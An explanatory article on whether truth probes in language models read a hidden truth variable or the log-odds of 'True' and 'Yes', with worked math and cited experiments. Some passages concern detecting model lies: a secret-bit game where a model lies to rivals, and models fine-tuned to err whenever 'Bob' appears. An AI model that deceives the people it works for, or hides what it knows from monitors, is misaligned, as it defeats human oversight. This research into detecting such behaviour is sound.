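# Do truth directions in language models track a hidden truth variable or the log-odds of "True" and "Yes"?

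## Truth directions, token log-odds and the two explanations

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To get those probabilities, it first computes long lists of numbers called activations. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these activations along which true and false statements separate. Since about 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that a very simple classifier, using only the activations, can tell true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones such as "The city of Paris is in Australia".

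The classifier may be picking up a hidden variable in the model that represents whether a statement is true. Alternatively, it may only be measuring how strongly the model favours words like "True" and "Yes", in which case it adds little to simply asking the model. The difference matters most to people who hope to use such classifiers as lie detectors, because a classifier that only predicts the model's answer will not detect when that answer is false.

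"Truth" has a narrow meaning here. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines it as agreement with the gold label, the "true" or "false" that a dataset's makers assigned to each statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) study only simple, uncontroversial factual statements. They exclude insincere opinions, answers to questions, and cases where a model obeys an instruction to answer wrongly. Even then, they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because these nearly always coincide with truth in statements about cities and countries.

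### One sentence on its way through a model

Given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France.", a language model first splits it into tokens, here roughly the seven words and the full stop. It converts each token to a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token and layer is an activation. Each layer computes an update from the activations and adds it to them, and researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Poulis and colleagues study most closely, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. An activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the activations at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence.

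After the last layer the model turns activations into scores. It stores one unembedding vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The dot product of that vector with the final activation $h$ (after a rescaling step) is the token's logit, $z_t = u_t \cdot h$. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives the next-token probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

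At the full stop after "France", the model assigns most of the probability to tokens that could begin another sentence and very little to "True". Getting a verdict requires adding a prompt, such as "This statement is:", to the end. Truth directions can therefore be studied at two positions. The statement position is the last token of the statement, and the verdict position is the token just before the model must output "True" or "False".

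Marks and Tegmark tested which activations in LLaMA-2-13B affect its verdict on a statement. They gave the model a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by a false statement putting Chicago in Canada and a request for a verdict. Then they ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved all the activations. They copied these one at a time into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy moved log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). Copies had an effect over the city's name, over the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt. When they sent the activations from the end of the prompt straight to the output layer, the top tokens were "true", "True" and "TRUE", so those activations already hold the answer. They hypothesized that the activations over the full stop store the statement's truth. The experiment can't confirm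 this, because copying a whole activation carries over everything in it, including any trace of which city the sentence was about.

### What a probe does

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and applies a threshold. Poulis and colleagues use a standard form. They record the activation $h$ at the final token of each statement at one layer, subtract the average activation $\mu$, and compute

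$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ until $p$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. The resulting vector $w$ is the truth direction for that layer. The city dataset has 1,594 statements, half of them true, with 1,116 used for training and the other 478 for testing. A simpler method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. In larger models it classifies about as well. Contrast-consistent search searches for a direction without using labels.

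Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards, so flipping its sign would make the ranking perfect.

When researchers report a truth direction, they have found that a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates predicts the gold label on statements outside the training set. This success probably depends on what the model learned in training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs fell between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for the real model. But accurate prediction doesn't show whether the model uses the information, or whether the information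 is about truth. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a successful probe shows that an activation carries information correlated with the property of interest, but the activation may track a different, correlated property.

### A truth variable, or a leaning towards "True"

The latent-variable explanation is that the model works out whether a statement is true while reading it, and keeps the result as an internal quantity that many later predictions can use. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why training might produce this quantity. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that has registered the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second, even if the text contains no verdict word such as "True"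 or "Yes".

The log-odds explanation needs less machinery. Define the affirmation log-odds as

$$\Lambda = \log \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{False})} = z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}}$$

with "Yes" and "No" in the same roles where the prompt calls for them. The shared denominator cancels, which leaves a difference of two dot products, and that difference is itself a weighted sum of the final activation's coordinates. A linear probe could therefore land on it without the model holding any separate variable for truth.

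People who say that a truth direction tracks token log-odds may mean either the current log-odds or the if-asked log-odds. The current log-odds come from the next-token probabilities at the token the probe reads. For a probe at the full stop, they compare "True" and "False" as the next token after it. The if-asked log-odds are the ones the model would give if a request for a verdict came next. They describe a disposition that the output at the full stop may not show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a recent tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation shifts the chance of each token appearing now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand ordinary prompts. This only roughly matches the if-asked log-odds, because few of those prompts will contain a request for a verdict.

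The current log-odds are worth considering even though "True" is unlikely to follow a full stop, because they depend only on how probable "True" is relative to "False". If "True" has a probability of two in a million and "False" two in a hundred million, the ratio is 100 and the log-odds are about 4.6, the same as with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0099.

A small experiment by Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, shows the two quantities diverging in Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They used the Jacobian lens to add up the probability on words like "false" and "myth", and separately on words like "true" and "correct". A sentence frame that invites a judgment raised the probability of the "false" words by 2.4 to 3.5 orders of magnitude over a plain factual prompt, even when both sources in the text agreed that the claim was right.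 The raw probabilities therefore mostly reflected grammar. But with the frame held fixed, the ratio of "false" words to "true" words differed by about three orders of magnitude between prompts where the second source denied the claim and prompts where it confirmed it, and the sign of the ratio was right for 35 of 40 prompts. All the claims were true, so the ratio tracked the last source's opinion rather than the truth, and the model tended to repeat that opinion when it generated text.

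### Text probability

A probe might track a third quantity, text probability, which is the probability the model gives to the words of the statement itself, not to a verdict on it. "France" is a much more likely continuation of "The city of Paris is in" than "Australia" is, so true statements of this kind tend to have higher text probability. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of their city statements and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave them.

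*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear probe, a small nonlinear network, and a prompt that asks the model for a verdict and compares the probabilities of the two answer tokens. On plain true-or-false statements, all three reached an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All three got worse when typos, odd word order and translation made the text less probable, and the prompt got worse fastest. High accuracy on plain statements is therefore poor evidence for any one of the candidates over the others, and it is mostly what the early probing results showed.

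Inserting "not" into a statement can separate text probability from truth. Given "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, and across the negated city statements the correlation between truth and log probability drops to −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Those probes did well on Spanish-English word translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated. Text probability alone therefore cannot explain probes that succeed on both kinds of dataset.

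### Four tests

Several experiments could in principle distinguish whether a truth direction tracks a truth variable or the log-odds. The predictions below are for a probe at the statement position unless otherwise stated.

| Test | Latent truth variable | Current log-odds | If-asked log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the direction through the output layer | "True" and "False" need not stand out | "True" rises and "False" falls | Verdict words may appear only after later layers have done their work |
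| Probe where no verdict is due | Truth is readable | Truth is readable only if the ratio of two unlikely tokens happens to carry it | Truth is readable |
| Negate the statement | The score follows the truth of the negated statement | The score follows whatever the ratio does there | The score follows the verdict the model would give, mistakes included |
| Make the model answer falsely | The score keeps following the truth | At the verdict position, the score follows the false answer | It depends on which question one imagines |

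Researchers mostly use the logit lens for the output-layer test. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes it as projecting each layer's activation through the unembedding matrix to get a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The lens treats a middle-layer activation as if it were a final one. This often produces gibberish in early layers, so failing to find "True" there does little to settle which explanation is right. Finding it at the verdict position doesn't help much either, because under any explanation a model about to output "True" must represent the word by then.

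Probe results from positions where no verdict is due are evidence against the current log-odds, but the arithmetic of small probabilities above makes that evidence weaker than it might seem. These results don't distinguish a truth variable from the if-asked log-odds. The signal does get stronger once the model is asked for a verdict. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge proposed answers to questions, a somewhat different task from judging bare statements. A linear readout of the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.741 before the judgment question appeared and 0.818 just before the verdict.

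Negating statements is the clearest way to test whether a direction merely tracks text probability or an association such as the one between Paris and France. It is less useful for distinguishing a truth variable from the if-asked log-odds. A model that handles "not" correctly will call "The city of Paris is not in France" false, and its truth variable, if it has one, will agree. The log-odds and the truth variable differ only on statements where the model's verdict is wrong but the internal variable is right. Negating the question separates them better. If the prompt asks whether an answer is incorrect, the correct reply to a right answer becomes "No", even though the answer is still right.

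Making a model answer falsely can help distinguish the two explanations, but only if the probe's training data separates the truth from the expected answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are the same on every trial, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to exactly one. A low AUROC for truth on rival trials may therefore mean that the probe was tracking the expected answer all along, and it does not show that the model no longer represents the truth. In support of a hidden truth variable, Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*,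 fine-tuned models to make systematic arithmetic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple probes could still recover the correct answer.

The last entry in the table shows a weakness in the if-asked version. Its defenders have to say whether the instruction to lie also applies to the imagined question. If it does, the if-asked log-odds reverse along with the answer. If the question is neutral and lifts the instruction, the log-odds still track the truth, and then no probing result distinguishes them from a truth variable.

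### Why both can be right

Both explanations can also be true. Suppose the model computes a truth variable $T$ at the full stop and later layers use it to choose the verdict. Then the affirmation log-odds will be roughly $\Lambda = aT + b + \text{noise}$, with $a$ positive for a model that answers honestly, and a probe for either quantity will pick up the other. So we should expect probe scores to correlate with log-odds whichever explanation is correct.

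Intervening on the model does not by itself distinguish the two explanations. Marks and Tegmark took a direction that separates true from false statements about cities, including negated ones, and added it to activations around the full stop of false Spanish-English translations. The shift scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that LLaMA-2-13B labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Either a truth variable that feeds the verdict or a stored leaning towards "TRUE" would produce this result. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 in the same test, although probes built from that text classify truth badly. Jang and colleagues' test is slightly more informative because it changes the answer symbols. Adding their readout direction at an intermediate layer raised the logit of the response meaning "correct", relative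 to the other response, by 2.39 per unit when the responses were Yes and No. The increase was still 1.30 when the responses were A and B, which should not happen if the direction is tied only to the word "Yes".

The same experiments suggest that the answer can depend on the layer. Halfway through the network, the readout had an AUROC of 0.786 under the ordinary question, 0.781 when "No" meant correct, and 0.783 when the question was negated. Nine tenths of the way through, the AUROC was 0.813 under the ordinary question but had fallen to 0.648 and 0.632 under the other two. The signal in the middle layers therefore hardly depended on which word would express it, while near the output, the score from a probe fitted under the ordinary question partly reflected the choice of word.

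## Why a difference between output tokens is a linear direction

The softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, has the same denominator for every token. The denominator cancels from the affirmation log-odds, which reduce to a single dot product:

$$\Lambda = u_{\text{True}}\cdot h - u_{\text{False}}\cdot h = (u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}})\cdot h$$

The output direction is the fixed vector $d = u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}$. Any two tokens define such a direction, even "True" and "banana", so the existence of $d$ is no evidence that a model represents anything about truth. Experiments are needed to show whether activations move along $d$ when a statement changes from false to true.

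Suppose a toy model has three coordinates and three tokens, with $u_{\text{True}} = (1,0,1)$, $u_{\text{False}} = (-1,1,0)$ and $u_{\text{The}} = (3,0,-1)$. If $h = (2,1,-1)$, the logits are 1, −1 and 7, so "The" gets 99.7% of the probability, "True" 0.25% and "False" 0.03%. The output direction is $d = u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}} = (2,-1,1)$. The log-odds of "True" against "False" are $d \cdot h = 2$, so "True" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "False". Adding $(0,1,1)$, which is perpendicular to $d$, to $h$ raises the probability of "True" to 1.8%, but it raises the probability of "False" by the same factor, so the log-odds stay at 2. Adding half of $d$ instead would raise the log-odds to 5.

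The $h$ in this formula is the activation after the model's final rescaling. Llama models divide the activation by its root-mean-square size and multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. Since the divisor is positive, a weighted sum of the unscaled activation's coordinates still gives the sign of $\Lambda$, but not its size. The scaled and unscaled activations are easy to confuse in practice. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a case in Pythia, a family of open models, where the software returned the last block's activation after the rescaling but the intervention changed it before the rescaling, so the probe and the intervention were applied to different vectors.

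### Several words for one verdict

A model can also affirm a statement with "true" or "Yes". If $A$ is a set of affirming tokens and $N$ a set of denying ones, the denominator still cancels, but the sums stay inside the logarithms:

$$\Lambda_{A,N} = \log\sum_{a\in A} e^{u_a\cdot h} - \log\sum_{n\in N} e^{u_n\cdot h}$$

This is a difference of two log-sum-exps, and in general it isn't linear in $h$. Its slope is the average unembedding vector of the affirming tokens minus the average for the denying tokens, with each token weighted by its share of its side's probability. Those shares change with $h$, so the slope does too. If we add "Yes" to the toy model with $u_{\text{Yes}} = (0,2,1)$, then "Yes" and "True" are equally likely at the original $h$, and the slope is $(1.5, 0, 1)$. At $h = (2,2,0)$, "Yes" has 88% of the affirming probability and the slope is about $(1.12, 0.76, 1)$.

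The log-odds are often close to linear. A log-sum-exp over three tokens exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and if the tokens on each side keep the same relative probabilities, the log-odds are exactly linear apart from a constant. They can be further from linear when prompts call for different words, because "Yes" dominates in some and "True" in others. The size of this effect depends on whether $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$ points in the same direction as $u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}$.

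The directions for "True" and "Yes" overlap somewhat. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) multiplied the output weights of individual model components by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each component promotes. One component raises "true", "yes", "YES" and "TRUE" together and lowers "false" and "False". A Qwen model contained 6,310 directions that encode the True/False verdict in this way, and some pair Chinese words for true and false with the English ones. The search covered only the weights, so it doesn't show when these components are active.

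### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, build a definition of a concept on the same identity. A binary concept is a latent variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. It comes with counterfactual pairs, which are output words that differ only in that concept: "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation in the output layer if the difference $u_{Y(1)} - u_{Y(0)}$ is a positive multiple of one vector $\bar u$ for every pair. It follows that

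$$\log\frac{P(Y(1))}{P(Y(0))} = \alpha\,\bar u\cdot h, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where only $\alpha$ depends on the pair. The proof is the cancellation above, and all the empirical content is in the assumption that the pairs are parallel. For truth, the differences for "True" and "False", "Yes" and "No", and "correct" and "incorrect" would all have to point the same way.

Even when a concept fits the definition perfectly, a trained probe can find a direction that differs from the output direction. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe can use this correlation to predict whether a text is French, but the output direction does not include it.

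Their second point is that training doesn't determine angles. Multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $M$ and every final activation by $M^{-\top}$, the inverse of its transpose. Each dot product stays the same, and so does each probability, but the angles between the unembedding vectors change. To make angles meaningful, Park and colleagues choose an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words picked at random from the vocabulary, and arrive at

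$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, v$$

with the covariance taken over the vocabulary. They call this the causal inner product. It also turns the direction that measures a concept, $\bar u$, into the direction to add to an activation in order to change the concept, $\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\bar u$.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical forms, translations and relations such as country and capital, and none was truth. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between the output vectors of paired words pointed in much more similar directions than those between random words. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female direction to the model's hidden state made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king".

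The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than the steering, because most pairs of vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

### Why training might produce parallel pairs

Park and colleagues assume that the pairs are parallel. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain why in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model, a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies every text. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some concepts, like royalty, and leaves others open, like gender. Each combination of values for the concepts has its own token, so the next token reveals the value of every concept.

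Their first result concerns contexts that leave a concept open. It assumes that in these contexts, the learned log-odds between two tokens differing only in that concept always equal the concept's overall log-odds, which is a constant. Because of the cancellation, these log-odds are also the dot product of the context's activation with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. If the constant is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", the two difference vectors have the same dot product with every such activation. The vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these activations, and the theorem covers only the subspace that the activations span. The assumption holds when the concepts are independent, but fails if, for example, the odds of a female word are different for rulers and for nurses.

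A second argument uses contexts that settle the concept. When the text makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have zero probability and the log-odds should be infinite, so training keeps increasing the dot product. Many directions would allow this, but gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. Every pair of tokens has the same two contexts to separate, so all the differences become parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove this for fixed context activations. When the activations are also trained, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length, the difference between the two contexts also aligns with the difference between the tokens.

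These proofs cover a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept and an exponential loss. In the simulations, which used three to seven concepts and ordinary training, the average cosine between context and token directions was 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. In LLaMA-2-7B, Jiang and colleagues found that the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with the French–Spanish token direction than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

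If the result carries over to truth, a probe at the last layer of the verdict position should roughly match $d$, because the next token there reveals the verdict. The token after the statement's full stop usually doesn't reveal it, since the next word may be "The" or "It" whether the statement was true or false, so the central assumption fails there.

### Log-odds of a token and log-odds of truth

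Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that the next token reveals every concept. They start from the fact that if latent concepts $c$ lie behind a text $x$, the probability of the next token $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_c P(y\mid c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

A well-trained model must match this with its softmax. Taking logarithms of both and comparing tokens, they derive

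$$h \approx \mathbf{A}\,\big[\log P(c\mid x)\big]_c + \mathbf{b}$$

The final activation is approximately a linear map of the log-posteriors, which are the log probabilities of each setting of the concepts given the text. If two texts differ only in one binary concept, their activations differ along a fixed direction, and a linear classifier can recover the concept's probability.

Suppose that truth is one of these concepts, $T$. A probe would then measure something like $\log P(T{=}1\mid x)/P(T{=}0\mid x)$. This would combine the two explanations, because the probe would track log-odds, but those of a latent variable rather than a word. The token log-odds would follow from these latent log-odds. If writers always labelled true statements "True" and false ones "False", the two quantities would be equal after a request for a verdict. If writers got one label in ten wrong, the two would still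 rise together, but not linearly. A statement with a 90% chance of being true would have latent log-odds of 2.2 and token log-odds of 1.5. At 99.9%, the latent log-odds would be 6.9, but the token log-odds would be only 2.2, close to their maximum.

The theorem requires that the model has fitted the true distribution, that the unembedding vectors are varied enough, and that replacing one token with another only slightly changes which concepts one would infer. Most importantly, the text must almost determine the concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives each concept its own log-posterior in the formula, but it requires the remaining uncertainty about the concepts to approach zero. The approximation is therefore least reliable when the text leaves a statement's truth in doubt, which is also when a truth probe would be most useful.

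The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ depends on how much the concepts' probabilities change from one next token to another. The final activation therefore represents truth only because truth helps to predict words. Liu, Gong and colleagues checked their result on the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, which do not include truth, and found that each concept's classifier matched that concept's difference direction and not those of the other concepts.

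### Earlier layers and the missing word pair

Most truth probes read middle layers, where these theorems don't apply. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that both Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues define the model as a softmax over dot products between an activation and the unembedding vectors. That formula uses only the last layer's activation, and no one has proved that the theorems extend to middle layers.

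Truth also lacks a fixed pair of words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it so. They add that a pair can stand for several concepts, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. "Yes" and "No" have the same problem, since they accept and refuse requests as well as affirm and deny statements. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, but they still define a concept by the output. A prompt that asks for a verdict supplies the pair "True" and "False", but the concept this pair defines is the model's answer, which may be wrong.

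At an earlier layer $\ell$, the natural counterpart of $d$ is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to that layer's activation:

$$g_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell}\Lambda = J_\ell^\top\,(u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}), \qquad J_\ell = \frac{\partial h}{\partial h_\ell}$$

A small shift $\delta$ in $h_\ell$ changes the log-odds by about $g_\ell\cdot\delta$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the later layers carry this shift to the final activation $h$. For the current log-odds, $h$ and $h_\ell$ are at the same token. For the if-asked log-odds, a request for a verdict follows the statement, $h_\ell$ is at the statement's full stop, and $h$ is at the verdict position. The gradient $g_\ell$ differs from statement to statement, so comparing it with a single probe requires averaging it over many statements.

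The logit lens amounts to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) objects to this kind of shortcut. Two layers can have the same number of coordinates without those coordinates meaning the same thing, so moving a direction between layers requires an explicit map. $J_\ell$ is such a map, but only for small shifts, and it can miss information that the later layers process nonlinearly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) raises the same problem for the logit lens.

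Yao and colleagues also distinguish probe weights, which turn an activation into a score, from displacements, which are added to an activation. The gradient is the same kind of object as probe weights, while a mass-mean direction $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ is a displacement. The two can therefore be compared using the dot product $g_\ell\cdot\theta$, which predicts how much adding $\theta$ will change the log-odds and doesn't depend on how angles are defined.

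Marks and Tegmark measured an effect of this kind directly when they intervened on false translations. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would move the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. A gradient may not accurately predict the effect of a shift that large, so measuring it directly is more reliable.

A probe can also fail this test when a usable direction exists. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unregularized probes, which have no penalty on large weights, favour features that don't steer the model when intervened on. One of its test cases is people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, because earlier work had already found a direction there that changes the model's answers. A probe that can't steer the model in that case has missed a usable direction.

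### Why a low cosine proves little

A simpler check would be to compute the cosine between a probe and $d$, or between a probe and $g_\ell$, and to conclude from a value near zero that the probe reads something other than the verdict. The trouble is that the probe's weights depend on the noise in the data as well as on the signal. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, a standard linear classifier has weights

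$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Suppose there are only two coordinates. On average, true and false statements differ by 4 on the first and by 0 on the second. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The best probe has weights proportional to $(1,-9)$, because subtracting nine times the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first. If the model's verdict depends only on the first coordinate, then $d = (1,0)$, and the cosine between the probe and $d$ is 0.11, although both separate true from false statements very well.

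Changing the units changes the cosine too. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 and divide its weights by 10, every score stays the same, but the cosine rises from 0.11 to 0.74. Researchers often rescale coordinates before training a probe, and *Refit the Probe* warns that they have to convert the weights back before using them as a direction in the model.

The gap between a probe's weights and the difference of class averages depends on the data, and it can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes that separate successful from failed states on 25 tasks. It compared each probe's weights $w$ with $\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$, which recovers the direction along which the classes differ. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, whereas $\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$ and the difference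 of averages had a cosine of 0.99. The gap was smaller in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies reasoning and memorization and found a mean cosine of 0.85 between the weights and the difference of averages. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes both vectors from the same training set, using the plain difference to trace what the model computes and the difference corrected by the covariance to measure accuracy.

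Vectors that are nearly perpendicular can also have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared steering vectors found by optimization with ones found by subtracting averages. The cosines between the two kinds were at most 0.04 in absolute value, but both changed the models' behaviour to a comparable degree. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the cosine between a probe trained only on ally trials and one trained on a mixture was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the last layer in four experiments, even though the model's rate of deceiving rivals ranged from 47% to 100%. Jayabahu cautions that such a cosine doesn't measure how far a probe confounds the truth with the expected answer.

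A better comparison weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) does this for pairs of truth probes:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test activations, true and false together, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 0.92 in the two-coordinate example. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truthfulness transferred to another, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. According to the paper, this is because the activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, while the ordinary cosine gives every direction equal weight. The same formula could compare a truth probe with $g_\ell$,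 but a high value would be consistent with the probe tracking either a hidden truth variable or the log-odds of "True" and "Yes".

No published work appears to report the cosine between a truth probe and the True-minus-False output direction, weighted or not. The nearest measurement comes from a study of counting, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026). Probes recovered the number of items in a text almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.997), while the model's own output matrix, applied to the same activations, was right at most 23.4% of the time. The cosine between the probe and the output vectors for the digits was about 0.01, no larger than for random directions. The paper argues that the digits' output vectors have little to do with counting because digits mostly follow dates, ordinals and list markers in training text. Several kinds of probe, including a difference of averages, gave the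 same result, and the model was bad at counting, so the evidence doesn't rest on one cosine. "True" and "False" might have the same problem, since they often appear in computer code and quizzes.

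## How next-word prediction can produce a hidden truth variable

Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to occur near true ones and false statements near false ones. If so, then after a false statement a model should rely less on the facts it learned in training when it predicts the next claim. To do that, it needs some internal record that the first statement was false. They built a toy setting with this co-occurrence pattern, worked out how a one-layer model can exploit it, and then looked for the same behaviour in LLaMA3-8B.

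### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

To check the hypothesis, they used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels every event mentioned in a document as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened ("certain-false"), or something less definite. Of the 71,274 events labelled as certain either way, 2.09% were certain-false. If these were spread at random across documents, two events from one document would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.00090, about twice as high.

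However, the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, while the hypothesis is about whether claims are true. Li and colleagues asked annotators to judge from the text alone and ignore outside knowledge. An event is therefore certain-false when the text says it didn't happen, as in "the army did not attack", and that sentence may well be true. The documents come from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of Wikipedia pages, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. So the check shows that negated events cluster in encyclopedia articles, which is weak evidence that false claims cluster anywhere. The effect is also small, with one certain-false event raising the chance that another event in the same document is certain-false from about 2% to about 4%.

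The hypothesis may still be right, but the size of the incentive depends on how strongly false claims cluster in training text, which nobody has measured.

### What the hidden bit is worth

Every text in the miniature world has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. Here $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, say "France" and "Japan", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, say "Paris" and "Tokyo". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. A hidden bit $T$, which never appears in the text, determines whether the text is truthful. With probability $\rho$, $T$ is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise $T$ is 0, and each attribute is a random draw from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all attributes.

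Suppose that a model has memorised $g$ and has to predict $y'$, but takes no account of $T$. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute the probability $a$ and every other attribute the probability $b$, where

$$a = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}, \qquad b = \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Its average loss (the negative log probability of the token that actually comes) is the entropy of this distribution:

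$$L_{\neg T} = -a\log a - (|\mathcal{A}|-1)\,b\log b$$

A model that knows $T$ loses nothing on true texts. On false texts it can only guess among all the attributes, which costs $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, so

$$L_T = (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$$

As the number of attributes grows, $a$ approaches $\rho$, and the second term of $L_{\neg T}$ approaches $(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}| - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$. Subtracting $L_T$ leaves

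$$L_{\neg T} - L_T \;\to\; -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho)$$

This is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the average information in the bit $T$. It is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.72 bits at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. At $\rho = 1$ it is zero, because there are no false texts.

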